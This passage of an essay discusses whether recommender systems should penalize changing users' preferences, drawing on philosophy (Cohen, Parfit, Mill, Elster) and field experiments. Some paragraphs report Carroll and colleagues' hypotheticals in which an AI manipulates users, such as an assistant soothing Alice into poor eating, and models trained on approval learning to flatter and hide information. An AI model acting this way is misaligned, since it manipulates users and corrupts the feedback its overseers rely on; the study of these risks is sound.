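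A better defense of favoring present preferences is that changing them is risky. People know much more about living with their present preferences than with ones they have never had. A recommender increases the risk because its operator has an incentive to produce the tastes that earn the most money, whether or not they are good for the user.

This also answers the reversal test. A designer who distrusts the process that chooses the direction of change can distrust both a recommender that makes people more open and one that makes them less open, without believing that their present openness is ideal. But the argument applies only to influence from such a process. It also weakens as evidence accumulates that a change has done many people good by independent measures, because uncertainty then no longer justifies the same penalty. The present state can be risky too, as it is for someone with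 a gambling habit.

The risk matters less if a person can go back. Suppose a new taste has a 40 percent chance of making someone one point a month better off and a 60 percent chance of making them one point a month worse off. If they can drop it after a month, they lose 0.2 points on average in that month, but the chance of keeping a good taste for nine more months is worth 3.6, for an average gain of 3.4 points over ten months. If they cannot drop it, they lose 2 points on average over the same period, so at these odds the change is worth trying only if they can reverse it.

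That calculation is too optimistic about trials, because it assumes that after a month the person can still tell a good taste from a bad one. If the change also alters the standard they judge it by, they may keep a bad taste and be glad they did. Preventing a change can also be irreversible. For example, someone who never hears a language as a child can't later grow up with it. Irreversibility therefore supports a higher penalty for changes that are hard to undo, but it doesn't make inaction safe in general.

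### Attachment to what already exists

Costs and risks are reasons to keep the present state because of what changing it would lead to. *Rescuing Conservatism* (2012), by the philosopher G. A. Cohen, defends a different kind of reason. As Nebel states Cohen's principle, people have reason to preserve valuable things that exist, even when they could replace them with things of equal or greater value. In the Book of Job, for example, God allows Job's children to be killed and later gives him ten more. Job had reason to want to keep the children he already had, and nobody would tell him that the new ones made up for losing them.

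Nebel uses this principle to argue that status-quo bias can be fully rational. He defines the bias as any tendency to prefer a state because it is the present one, even if other motives contribute. His argument has two parts, one for each main view of where reasons for preferences come from.

On *subjective* theories, all such reasons come from what a person wants. Economists who hold these theories often call status-quo bias irrational, and Nebel argues that they can't justify this. Better information would not always remove the bias, since people show it even when they know as much about the alternatives as about the present option. Asking what people would want if they didn't know which option was in place assumes that this fact is irrelevant. And if critics call the bias arbitrary because nothing about the options supports the preference, they are appealing to the kind of reason that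 subjective theories reject.

On *objective* theories, reasons come from features of the things people prefer. Someone who opposes both raising and lowering human intelligence can then use Cohen's principle to argue that either change would damage valuable existing ways of life. This reason lets their preference pass the reversal test, though other considerations may still outweigh it.

Cohen denied that his view was a case of status-quo bias. He argued that Bostrom and Ord addressed beliefs about how good different outcomes are, whereas his principle concerns how people should treat valuable things. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu still suspected in 2013 that the bias influenced his view. Nebel shares their suspicion but argues that the bias doesn't discredit the principle, because acting on a good reason can itself make an outcome better.

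This defense depends on Cohen's principle being true, and Nebel says he has not given a new argument for it. He also warns that people may use it to rationalize keeping things as they are, especially when the present state involves injustice. The principle protects only what is valuable. Cohen's example of a mixed case is ancient Egypt, which had both the pyramids and slavery.

People who cannot get what they want often stop wanting it, and a person living under domination may even come to prefer being dominated. Dale Dorsey claims that such preferences don't determine what is good for the person because they show status-quo bias. He argues from the principle that whether one life is better for someone than another cannot depend on which is more likely to happen. Nebel replies that this principle is too strong, since it would also rule out transition costs as a reason. On his view, a preference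 for domination lacks authority because domination gives people reasons to want to escape it.

Even if Nebel is right, his argument gives little support to a penalty on preference change, because many of the tastes that a recommender tracks aren't valuable in Cohen's sense. Nebel doubts that even the original Coca-Cola recipe, whose withdrawal in 1985 angered many customers, was valuable for its own sake. A lifelong devotion to folk music is a better candidate, and so is a person's self-image. Nebel discusses Erin, a failed dancer from one of Dorsey's examples who has taught herself to prefer painting. If she later learns that she could succeed as a dancer, she has some reason to remain a painter, because she would otherwise lose her image of herself as a painter.

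Erin's case counts against the initial-preference baseline. She valued dancing at the start but now values painting. A system that served her initial preferences would push her back toward dancing and damage the existing thing that Cohen's principle protects. The principle also does not distinguish changes that a system causes from changes that would have happened anyway, so it gives no special support to natural drift.

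### Choosing between selves

Someone has to decide how much weight to give the preferences of Erin the dancer against those of Erin the painter. Derek Parfit considered this question in *Reasons and Persons*, using the case that Carroll and colleagues adapted for their reluctant poet example. As a young man, Parfit most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted to be one even if he later lost the desire. He found it hard to believe that this past desire gave him any reason to write poems once he no longer wanted to.

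Another of Parfit's cases makes it harder to dismiss the earlier self. A young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates signs a document that gives the land to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke. He regards his ideals as essential to who he is, so he makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later asks her to. In middle age he does ask, and many people feel that she is still bound by her promise to the young man. His ideals seem to have a claim that an old taste in videos lacks, so coming first cannot be what gives a preference authority.

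Krister Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) considers choices that determine what the person will prefer. For example, someone may know that they will prefer being single if they marry and being married if they stay single. The tempting rule of choosing whatever the resulting self will approve of rules out both options. It also rules out both options for Derek the poet, who wants a poet's life only as long as he doesn't have it. But it allows both options for Bob, who comes to love conspiracy videos if the system shows them to him and dislikes them otherwise.

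In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes giving weight to all of a person's past, present and future selves and choosing the option with the best weighted total. The 2022 objective similarly amounts to a weighted sum of an item's value to the current self, the initial self and the self the person would have become without the system. All three had equal weight in the 2022 experiments. On this reading, the penalty weight is a judgment about how much a former self should count, and the designer has to defend it as one. Giving weight to the self that natural drift would have produced is harder to justify, because that person never exists to live with the result.

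Weighting selves also creates a difficulty when a machine makes the choices. People planning their own lives usually have limited control over who they will become. A system that can shape its users and is scored on satisfying their future selves can raise its score by making those selves easy to satisfy.

Carroll and colleagues try to avoid setting weights by giving every possible self a veto. A policy qualifies only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. This protects every self from being made worse off than it would be without the system, but no self can veto inaction, however badly inaction turns out for it. They acknowledge that such conservatism risks "privileging inaction". As with the reversal test, a defender of the rule therefore has to explain why doing nothing deserves a position that no other policy has.

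### When influence produces its own approval

Perhaps the latest self should decide, since people often understand their lives better in retrospect. Carroll and colleagues call this the *final-reward objective*. It scores every step by the preferences the person has at the end:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R_{\theta_H}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big],$$

where $\theta_H$ is the person's cognitive state after the last step. The paper describes the result as carte blanche for influence. Bob's case shows why, since he initially values each conspiracy video at −100 but comes to value them at +100 after the first.

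| Preferences used to score the videos | One video | Three videos |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's initial preferences | −100 | −300 |
| Bob's preferences as he starts each video | −100 | +100 |
| Bob's final preferences | +100 | +300 |

Manipulating Bob causes no early loss under the final-reward objective, because the changed Bob approves of the first video. The system therefore has an incentive to manipulate him even if it optimizes only one step ahead.

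Carroll and colleagues give a less extreme example. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant, whose training rewards her future satisfaction, has learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content. She endorses what the assistant did, although her earlier self would have been horrified.

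The paper describes a similar risk in a common way of training language models, in which people compare finished responses and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Because people judge a response after reading it, a model can do well by changing how they judge. The paper suggests that this may lead models to flatter people, sound authoritative and hide information.

Later approval is still evidence that a change was good if people are less likely to approve of bad changes. Suppose half of all changes are good, and people later approve of 90 percent of the good ones and 30 percent of the bad ones. Learning that someone approves of a change then raises the chance that it was good from 50 to 75 percent. But a system trained to win approval could become so skilled at it that people approve of 95 percent of both kinds. Their approval would then be useless as evidence, because the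 chance that the change was good would stay at 50 percent.

How much weight an approval deserves depends on facts outside the preferences themselves. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch when an AI trainer could nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged, but once she is energized she is glad of it and wants the trainer to do it again. Her case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's, with the same rewards and the same effects of each action, so any rule based only on how the rewards change must treat the two alike. Yet many people would accept her later approval and reject his.

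The earlier self's disapproval has the same weakness, because it rests on preferences that advertising, family or a previous recommender may have produced. A designer who discredits later approval because of its origins also has to ask where the baseline preferences came from.

### What a defense based on caution leaves standing

A designer can defend the penalty as caution by arguing that nobody knows which changes are good, that the system has an incentive to cause profitable ones, and that users' approval may result from its influence. This defeats the simplest status-quo objection, that the designer believes present tastes are best. The designer can be cautious without believing that, just as a doctor can withhold an untested drug without believing that the patient is well.

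The objection to the starting date still holds. Uncertainty about where a system is leading someone is no reason to trust the preferences they had when measurement began, particularly if another system had been shaping them until then. The date matters much less if the baseline is natural drift, but that drift has to be estimated, and a cautious approach must also allow for error in the estimate.

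Caution also does not justify penalizing every change at the same rate. A cautious designer would set a higher penalty weight for changes that are hard to reverse or especially profitable for the system, and a lower one where independent evidence shows that people benefit. The 2022 formula uses fixed weights, so it penalizes a passing interest in chess as much as a lasting addiction to betting if both change the value of the chosen items by the same amount.

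Finally, caution is not a reason to undo a change that someone has already settled into. In the 2022 simulation, the penalized long-horizon recommender chose items that suited users' initial preferences better than their current ones. Moving people back toward an earlier taste also induces a preference shift, with its own drawbacks and uncertain results, so a designer who penalizes influence out of caution would have to penalize that too.

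## What users may lose in discovery and growth

Users lose something when a system avoids changing their preferences in ways they would have welcomed. How much they lose depends on what the system would have changed, and behavioral data can easily mislead a designer about this.

### Knowing about something, liking it and learning to like it

Suppose a woman who never played jazz in her music app now plays it every evening. She may have just learned that the app has jazz. She may have known about it, assumed it wasn't for her, and found out from one album that it suits her long-standing love of guitar solos. Or she may have come to enjoy music she didn't enjoy before.

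Her preferences have changed only if she acquired a new taste. In the notation of the 2022 paper, learning that the app has jazz gives her more items $x$ to choose from, and learning that jazz suits her gives her a more accurate belief about one of them. Either way, her taste $u$ stays the same, so she judges music by the same standards as before.

Interviews can help to separate these cases, whereas a click log shows only that she played no jazz for a long time and then a lot of it. *What Is Serendipity?* (2025), an interview study, describes serendipity as accidentally coming across content that feels fortuitous, refreshing and enriching, and it identifies a "taste-broadening" variety.

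The 2022 method can partly distinguish a new option from a new taste. Its choice model accounts for what each slate contained, so it doesn't infer that a user dislikes jazz if the app never offered any. But the model also assumes that users know how much they would value each item. Suppose a slate contains equal numbers of cooking videos, which a user values at 0.6, and documentaries about bread. The user would value the documentaries at 0.8 but expects only 0.2 because their titles are dull. Under the 2022 simulation's choice rule, with the setting for its most predictable users, the user picks a documentary 17 percent of the time. This rises to 69 percent once the user knows what the documentaries are like. The model cannot represent a mistaken expectation, so it infers that the user's liking rose from 0.2 to 0.8. Each documentary then adds 0.6 to the distance from the initial preferences,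 although only the user's information has changed.

Carroll and colleagues tested their method in simulation with a mistaken choice model, and the method still estimated preferences about as well as a benchmark given the true rules of preference change. They also found that worse choice models predicted users' choices less accurately, which could alert a designer to the problem. A designer might not get that warning with the bread documentaries, because a model that wrongly treats learning as a change of taste can still predict the clicks correctly.

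The ideal version of natural drift would avoid this problem. It assumes a user who has access to all content and already knows what exists and what suits them, so the baseline would include those discoveries. Random slates are a poor substitute because a user who sees random selections from a catalog of millions may never come across the album that would have suited them.

It isn't always clear whether someone has discovered what they like or acquired a new taste. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that someone who grows to love good music may have had the same underlying tastes throughout and built up the capacity to enjoy it. On that view, people's preferences hardly ever change. By contrast, the broad definition by Franklin and colleagues covers any process that produces a liking, so a person's preferences would change even when they find a song that suits their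 old tastes.

### How the baseline terms treat a new interest

In the earlier two-item example, the chess video gained nothing from the initial-taste term because it had nothing in common with cooking. Similarly, an item unrelated to both baselines gains nothing from either baseline term. If the user now values such an item at $w$, the 2022 objective with equal weights scores it at only a third of $w$, however much the user comes to love it.

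Penalizing preference change especially disadvantages tastes that take time to acquire. Suppose a listener values familiar songs at 0.6 an evening, now and under both baselines. Opera would be worth nothing to her for the first three evenings and 1 on each evening after that. Over ten evenings, opera yields 7 points of engagement and familiar songs yield 6, so a long-horizon system without a penalty would introduce her to opera. If engagement and the two baselines are weighted equally, opera scores only about 2.3, because both baselines value it at 0, while familiar songs still score 6. Opera scores higher only if the two penalty weights add up to less than one seventh of the total weight.

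A myopic system would never introduce this listener to opera, with or without the penalty, because the first evening would be worth 0 instead of 0.6. The penalty therefore keeps her from developing a taste for it only if the alternative is a system that looks further ahead, and that kind of system also has the strongest incentive to manipulate her.

The penalty is smaller for interests close to the old ones, like the folk-electronic hybrid in the first example. A penalized system has much less incentive to show people anything further away.

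### Why people may want to be changed

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives the classic argument for trying unfamiliar ways of living, which he called "experiments of living." Mill gave several reasons not to rely on custom. The experience behind a custom may be too narrow, or people may have interpreted it wrongly. A sound custom may not suit a particular person. Even a custom that suits them will do little to develop their abilities if they follow it only because it is the custom.

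Mill's first two reasons also apply to a baseline built from past clicks. That baseline records what someone liked among the limited range of things they had tried, as interpreted by a choice model. Mill thought that other people also benefit when someone tries new things. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he judged the better of two pleasures to be the one that people who know both prefer. If a penalty means that fewer pop fans get to know opera, fewer people can compare the two.

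But Mill's argument doesn't favor a feed with no penalty on preference change. His experimenters choose what to try, and he scorned people who let the world choose their plan of life for them. When a platform decides what someone will try and judges the result by viewing time, the platform rather than the user is running the experiment.

Some things take more than a trial to appreciate. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard discusses a student who takes a music class because she wants to come to value classical music. The student can't yet hear most of what makes the music worth listening to, so she can't fully explain why she should make the effort. Callard calls her reasons *proleptic*, meaning that they rest partly on motives she already has, such as wanting to please a teacher, and partly on a value she expects to understand only later. Callard thinks the student is acting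 rationally and is partly responsible for the person she becomes.

A penalty would make it harder for a music app to help this student. Symphonies have little or no value under her initial preferences, or under natural drift if she wouldn't have learned to enjoy them without the app. The choice model also assumes that people mostly pick what they already like. When she selects a symphony that bores her, the model infers that she has begun to enjoy it, so the estimated preference shift starts to grow before her taste has changed.

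Callard's account doesn't cover everyone whose tastes have changed. A listener who now loves symphonies because autoplay kept playing them may be as happy with her new taste as the student is, but she wasn't working toward it. The student has a *meta-preference*, a preference about which preferences to have, and a designer who wanted to respect it would need to give her a way to express it.

People often use education and therapy to change. A literature teacher assigns novels that few students would have picked, partly hoping they will come to enjoy such books and judge them better. In exposure therapy for a fear of flying, patients repeatedly face what they most want to avoid until it frightens them less. Depression can take away a person's interest in nearly everything, so in a treatment called *behavioral activation*, patients schedule walks or visits to friends before they feel any wish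 to go.

If a patient wouldn't have overcome a fear of flying without a therapy app, equal weights would base two thirds of the app's objective on the preferences of someone who still had that fear. Exposure therapy would score badly even after it had begun to work, while soothing conversation would score well.

These cases support exempting particular changes more than they support dropping the penalty. A patient being treated for a fear of flying has asked for one specific change and can check whether it has happened. An app might cure the fear but also make the patient dependent on daily conversations with it, and a penalty could apply only to the dependence. Users of an entertainment feed usually haven't agreed to any such change. Children at school haven't either, so compulsory education needs a different justification, such as the wider range of lives it makes possible.

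### What field experiments have measured

Field experiments show how far recommenders widen what people find and use, but they measure behavior, which can change without a change in taste. A 2019 experiment on Spotify also shows how much the result depends on the measure. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) covers 852,937 subscribers who had never streamed or followed a podcast. For two weeks, Spotify offered all of them a shelf of ten podcasts. Just under half saw recommendations based mainly on their music listening, and the rest saw the podcasts most popular with people of their age, gender and country.

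Holtz and colleagues found that a personalized shelf increased podcast streams by 28.9 percent, mostly because more people tried a podcast. Among people who streamed at least one, listening was 11.5 percent less diverse across categories with personalization. This comparison isn't causal, because personalization also affected who became a listener, but an estimate that adjusts for this also shows a decrease. When they included everyone and gave people who streamed nothing a diversity of zero, diversity was 21 percent higher with personalization. The same two weeks of data could therefore be cited as evidence of narrowing or of discovery, depending on whether people who streamed nothing are counted.

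Personalization also made listening slightly less diverse in parts of the app that the experiment had not altered. Holtz and colleagues thought this might mean that recommendations affect preferences. But the effects shrank quickly after the trial, and some disappeared, which suggests that most users' tastes had not changed. The later weeks are weaker evidence, because Spotify gave everyone the personalized shelf in late May. An earlier field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar found roughly the opposite pattern: individual diversity did not fall, but overall diversity did.

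Exploration, in which a recommender shows items of uncertain appeal to learn from users' responses, is a more direct attempt at discovery. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, tested it on a short-video platform with billions of users. They note that exploration often has no effect on engagement or reduces it in ordinary trials, but argue that part of the benefit comes later, as people can find a larger range of videos. When they reserved places in the feed for new and little-watched videos, 58.5 percent more videos went on to receive over 1,000 positive interactions within a week. In another test, they hid random parts of the catalog from users for four weeks, and fewer users had satisfying visits, with satisfaction predicted from survey data.

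A third trial lasted six weeks and used a ranking system that gave uncertain items a better chance of being shown. The number of topics a user responded to positively rose by 1.25 percent. Su and colleagues suggest that the system helped users discover new interests, but users would also respond to more topics if they were finding more videos that suited their existing tastes.

Newer trials use language models to suggest interests outside a user's history. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports one that ran for over 30 days on a Google video platform. Users engaged with 0.04 percent more topics, and the number of users with several lasting topics rose by 0.03 percent. The paper describes this as turning chance discoveries into "sustained, long-term interests", but the trial measured only what people watched.

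Another of its results fits better with people discovering tastes they already had. Users were 13.6 percent more likely to watch a video from the suggested new interests than one from a summary of their existing interests. A taste that takes time to acquire would not produce such a quick response. The platform's ranking system also showed the novel videos about 41 percent less often, so the ones it did show may have been unusually good matches.

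Other recent trials mostly measure exposure or choice:

- *Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs* (2025) added a source of novel recommendations for users of Dewu, a Chinese shopping app. Two measures of novelty rose by 4.62 and 4.85 percent.
- *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week Netflix experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. Each group saw more titles of one type, such as television series, so the design measures how people switch between titles when some become more prominent.
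- *NEXT* (2026) reports a trial lasting several weeks on a short-video platform with about 100 million users. The number of distinct videos people saw rose by 0.51 percent.
- *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) compared recommendations with and without explanations for five weeks, among tens of millions of members. Viewing of titles they had not watched before rose by 0.2 percent. Explanations give people information, so this gain doesn't require any change in taste.

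A change in behavior may last even if tastes stay the same. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analyze a one-week campaign in 2022 on one of China's largest short-video platforms. The platform had 28 celebrities record short videos telling people to go to sleep, and promoted the videos between 1 and 5 a.m. to a random tenth of its users. In a sample of 200,000 people, late-night use rose by 14.75 percent among those assigned to the campaign, and some of the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

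The platform promoted a reminder to each user only until one appeared in their feed, so repeated promotion cannot explain the result. Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been underestimating some users' interest in celebrities, and that it recommended more celebrity content once the reminders revealed that interest. On this account, the recommender corrected its estimate of tastes that had not changed. This explanation is an inference, because the platform randomized the promotion but not the system's later learning. If it is right, a penalty based on clicks could treat the extra viewing as a preference shift and push the recommender back toward underestimating those users' interest.

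### The comparison with existing recommenders

Ordinary recommenders may also narrow people's tastes, so it is unfair to compare a penalized system with an ideal one that shows everyone what they would come to love. Su and colleagues describe a common feedback loop in which users can respond only to what the system shows them, and it then shows them more of what they responded to.

Some models suggest that this loop changes tastes as well as viewing. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyzes a recommender that assumes users' tastes are fixed, although it pulls those tastes toward whatever it recommends. In this model, algorithms that explore less and rely more on what they have already learned can polarize users' preferences. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, tastes also converge on an item shown repeatedly, and the unpenalized long-horizon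 system in the 2022 simulation drove most users toward the same taste. Compared with such systems, a penalty could protect variety, but only the variety users had at the baseline, so someone who began with narrow tastes would gain little.

*Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) shows that a designer who penalizes harmful outcomes instead of preference change would still need to account for changing tastes. In the paper's model, the system never recommends harmful items, but users who reject its recommendations may find such items elsewhere. If tastes are fixed, adding a penalty for harm doesn't change the best policy. The system should still recommend whatever the user is most likely to click, because each click keeps the user away from harmful items. If tastes move toward whatever people choose, this policy can fail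 badly.

All these models assume that recommendations change tastes, but the effects in the Spotify trial faded, and Kalra explained the Indian results with fixed preferences. If tastes are fixed and the penalized system estimates them correctly, its three terms agree and the penalty does users no harm. If the system instead mistakes learning for a change of taste, users lose discoveries without gaining any protection.

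None of the trials described here tested a penalty on preference change, so none measured how much people discover under one. A direct test would randomly assign users to a platform's usual recommender or to the same recommender with a penalty. Some weeks after the trial, both groups would rate the same set of unfamiliar items. Giving everyone a sample of each item first would help distinguish people who had never come across it from people who had not acquired a taste for it.

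## Who decides which preferences are authentic

Whether a user has lost something depends on which preferences we judge by. The listener who would have learned to love opera loses a great deal by the standards she would have developed, but nothing by her earlier ones. The paternalism objection is that the penalty leaves the choice of standard to the designer, who has no special authority to make it.

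### Judgments inside the formula

A designer first has to decide what counts as a preference. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2024 that methods for learning preferences from behavior also pick up moods, beliefs and appetites. Someone who has just eaten breakfast doesn't want an assistant to order another, and a learning method may record this as a change of preference. It may also infer that an unskilled chess player who keeps losing wants to lose.

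Separating users' beliefs from their preferences gives the designer more to decide. A system that gets credit whenever users think it has served them well can earn credit by deceiving them. The designer could instead score each action by how users would judge it if their beliefs were correct. For a news feed, the designer would then have to decide which beliefs about politics or medicine are correct.

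The measure of distance also depends on what the designer thinks matters. Suppose a user switches from watching calm political discussions to watching furious ones. If the designer describes videos only by topic, both kinds have the same vector, so the 2022 formula shows no change. If calm and furious political videos have separate coordinates, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the user's old and new tastes have nothing in common, and the distance is as large as for a complete switch from cooking to chess. On a real platform, a neural network often produces these coordinates from viewing data, so two videos count as similar roughly when the same people watch both. This is also a judgment about similarity, though perhaps nobody made it deliberately.

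The designer must also pick a baseline and a penalty weight. It would be convenient if the mathematics could settle these choices.

### Two stories with the same mathematics

Carroll and colleagues argue that even if every case has a correct answer, a formal model may not contain enough information to determine whether an AI should influence a person's preferences. They compare Bob, who may become a conspiracy theorist, with Diana, whose AI trainer may nudge her off the couch. In the model, the two cases differ only in their labels, so a rule based on the rewards and the effects of each action must treat both people alike. If the right answers are to leave Bob alone and to nudge Diana, the rule gets one of them wrong.

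They assume those two answers only for the sake of argument. Nudging Diana may be paternalistic, since she may have good reason to want some peace. Their summary of the examples marks leaving her alone as roughly acceptable and nudging her as hard to assess. Someone who would leave both people alone can therefore use one rule for this pair. But the argument needs only one pair of cases with the same structure and different right answers, and such pairs are easy to find. For example, we could replace the trainer with a physiotherapy app whose user dreads the first exercises after an operation and is glad of all the later ones.

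An obvious response is that the model is incomplete. Conspiracy videos mislead Bob but exercise doesn't mislead Diana, and a model that included this difference would distinguish the two cases. Carroll and colleagues accept that their result partly depends on what the model leaves out, but they doubt that anyone could elicit everything relevant from people and express it as rewards. Even if that were possible, someone would still have to decide whether being misled or being tired discredits a preference.

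A designer can write separate rules for small examples like these. But a social media recommender influences people's hobbies, travel plans and politics at once, and a single objective has to cover them all.

### Choosing one reward function

A designer who accepts that a choice is unavoidable can make it openly. Carroll and colleagues call the result the *privileged-reward objective*. The designer names one cognitive state, $\theta^*$, as the correct one and scores every step by its reward function:

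$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R_{\theta^*}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big].$$

The initial-preference objective is the special case in which $\theta^*$ is the person's starting state. The designer may also choose a state the person will never be in. In 2004, for example, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Other researchers have tried to remove the effects of known biases from people's choices and serve the preferences that remain.

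According to the paper, this objective is acceptable as long as the chosen reward function leads to good behavior. Choosing that function is difficult because Bob's two states call for opposite policies. Even a defensible choice may not keep the person in the privileged state, as the case of Derek the poet showed.

There is also no reliable way to discover the right state. A designer could try to ask people for their judgments under ideal conditions, fully informed and calm, but nobody is ever in those conditions. The alternative is to infer people's true preferences from their flawed choices. This can't be done in general from behavior alone, because the same choices imply different preferences under different assumptions about people's biases. A user who clicks on a misleading headline may like such headlines, or she may like news and be easy to mislead.

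### Nudges and the inner rational agent

Economists and lawyers have argued about this problem for more than two decades. In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron* (2003), Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler considered a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever comes first in the line. Someone has to decide the order of the food, and they suggested putting the fruit before the cake, as long as customers can still easily take the cake. They later called such interventions *nudges*. Nudges are meant to correct errors such as impatience and inattention so that people do better by their own standards.

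*The Storrs Lectures* (Sunstein, 2013) gives a longer defense of paternalism. Sunstein argues that the setting in which people choose always influences them, whether in a grocery store or on a website. Competition protects people from some of their mistakes, but companies that decline to exploit mistakes can lose out to rivals that do. He concludes that serious errors can justify paternalism, usually in the form of disclosures, warnings and default rules. He thinks the strongest objections concern welfare more than autonomy: officials may overlook differences between people, prevent them from learning, give in to interest groups or make the same errors as everyone else.

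A penalty on preference change resembles a nudge if users can still find everything by searching. A platform that ranks betting videos lower is like a cafeteria that puts cake near the end of the line. But cafeteria customers can still see the cake, whereas users of a feed can't see what a penalty has removed from it. Users who don't know that someone has made this judgment for them will find it hard to reject.

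Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden question whether nudges serve people's own standards. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), they argue that many behavioral economists picture each person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. *Preference purification* is the attempt to remove the shell's effects and recover what the inner agent wants. Infante and colleagues object that nobody has shown that such an agent exists, with stable preferences of its own. They imagine a customer with perfect information, attention and self-control who still wants cake more when it is at the front of the line, without making an error of reasoning. This customer would have no underlying preference between cake and fruit for a planner to respect.

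Feeds may work the same way. A person may want more chess after watching chess and more cooking after watching cooking, without making a mistake. A designer who tries to remove the feed's influence and find out what the person really wants would have to supply the answer themselves. Estimating natural drift doesn't require an inner agent, since it only involves predicting what someone would want in a different setting. But the designer still needs a reason to give that setting more authority than the actual one.

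This criticism leaves room for correcting some mistakes. If a headline promises a cure and the article contains none, a reader who clicked for the cure has made a mistake by her own standards. A mistake is much harder to identify when a reader has simply come to enjoy something new.

### From light restrictions to heavy ones

In *Little Brother Is Watching You* (2009), Rizzo and Whitman argued that mild paternalism tends to grow. Sunstein and Thaler had written that the burden of rejecting a planner's choice lies on a continuum. Rizzo and Whitman trace this continuum from the order of food in a cafeteria to automatic enrollment in retirement plans, to rights that workers can waive only on terms the law allows, and then to outright bans. Each step is small, so there is no obvious place to stop.

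Critics who warn of a slippery slope claim only that a policy becomes more likely to expand, and they give reasons that apply even if policymakers are rational. Once a government has paid to set up an agency, it can extend a policy cheaply. Voters and politicians take an existing rule as evidence that similar rules are acceptable. Interest groups press for small extensions, and the officials who consider these requests may not be the ones who promised restraint.

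A penalty weight can be set anywhere on a continuum. Once a platform can estimate its users' baseline preferences, an engineer can triple the weight by changing one number. With little extra work, the company could also replace the baseline with preferences it considers healthier.

But Rizzo and Whitman acknowledge that a continuum doesn't determine which way policy will move. A commercial platform may face pressure to shrink the penalty, because penalizing the recommender can reduce engagement. The slippery-slope argument is stronger if a government requires the penalty or if a company profits from a particular baseline. Colin Camerer and colleagues, whose proposals Rizzo and Whitman also criticize, had already answered that policymakers should consider how each policy affects the appeal of later ones, rather than avoid new policies.

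### Tastes shaped by what is available

The philosopher Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) offers a reason to doubt that designers should accept users' present tastes as they are to avoid judging which are authentic. *Adaptive preferences* are preferences that people have unintentionally adjusted to fit what they can get, as when the fox in the fable can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster contrasts this with deliberately trying to want what is available, which he considers compatible with autonomy. He asks why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a good society if their lack of options has already shaped those wants.

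In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, who had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government program encouraged them to see it as unacceptable. Nussbaum argues that a just society can't rely only on what people say they want, and she defends a list of things that everyone should be able to do, such as live in good health and take part in politics.

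Donald Bruckner argues in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing. Most people fit their ambitions to their circumstances to some extent, and a life built on those ambitions can be a good one. Bruckner's test is whether the person endorses the preference on reflection.

Neither accepting nor discounting a user's present tastes is neutral. Suppose a woman using a job site has stopped looking at engineering jobs because local employers never hired women. If the site uses her initial preferences as the baseline, it gains little by showing her those jobs, even after employers start hiring women. If it shows them anyway and she becomes interested, the penalty counts her interest as an induced preference shift. A designer could avoid this result by ignoring her low initial interest, but that assumes the preference isn't her own.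 The assumption could be wrong, because she may have found another career that she likes better.

Bruckner's test would give the decision back to her. A click log doesn't record what she endorses, though, so the site would have to ask. Her answer might not settle the matter, because people can adapt what they endorse as well as what they want. The women in Nussbaum's example might have endorsed their contentment if asked before the program began.

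### What people do when they choose for others

Experiments suggest that designers would find it difficult to set aside their own tastes when judging other people's. In *Knowledge and Freedom* (Grossmann, 2024), students in Germany and the Netherlands acted as "Choice Architects" for another participant, who faced a choice between €15 and a lottery that paid €20 with an 80 percent chance and otherwise nothing. The Choice Architects could impose either option or let the other person decide, and they had no money at stake.

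Architects mostly left well-informed people alone. In an experiment with 600 architects, 22 percent intervened when the other person knew nothing about the odds, compared with about 8 percent when the person knew them exactly. An earlier experiment with 300 architects found that interventions fell as the other person saw more sample draws from the lottery. When architects could decide whether to inform someone, about 80 percent did. Those who intervened in the choice were 30 percentage points less likely to inform the person.

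When choice architects intervened, their own tastes affected what they imposed. Among the 132 who overruled an uninformed person, those who preferred the safe €15 themselves were about 26 percentage points more likely to impose it, even after Grossmann accounted for what they believed informed people would choose.

In another part of the experiment, the architects knew which option an uninformed person would have chosen with full information. They were about 25 percentage points more likely to impose the safe option if the person would have chosen it, so they took that person's preference into account. The data were too imprecise to show whether it influenced them more than their own preference. When the architect and the other person both preferred the safe option, 43 of the 54 architects who intervened imposed it. When both preferred the lottery, only 12 of the 23 who intervened imposed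 the lottery. Some architects seem to have thought they should impose the safe option regardless of what anyone preferred. Grossmann suggests that they may have wanted to avoid regret or guilt if the lottery paid nothing.

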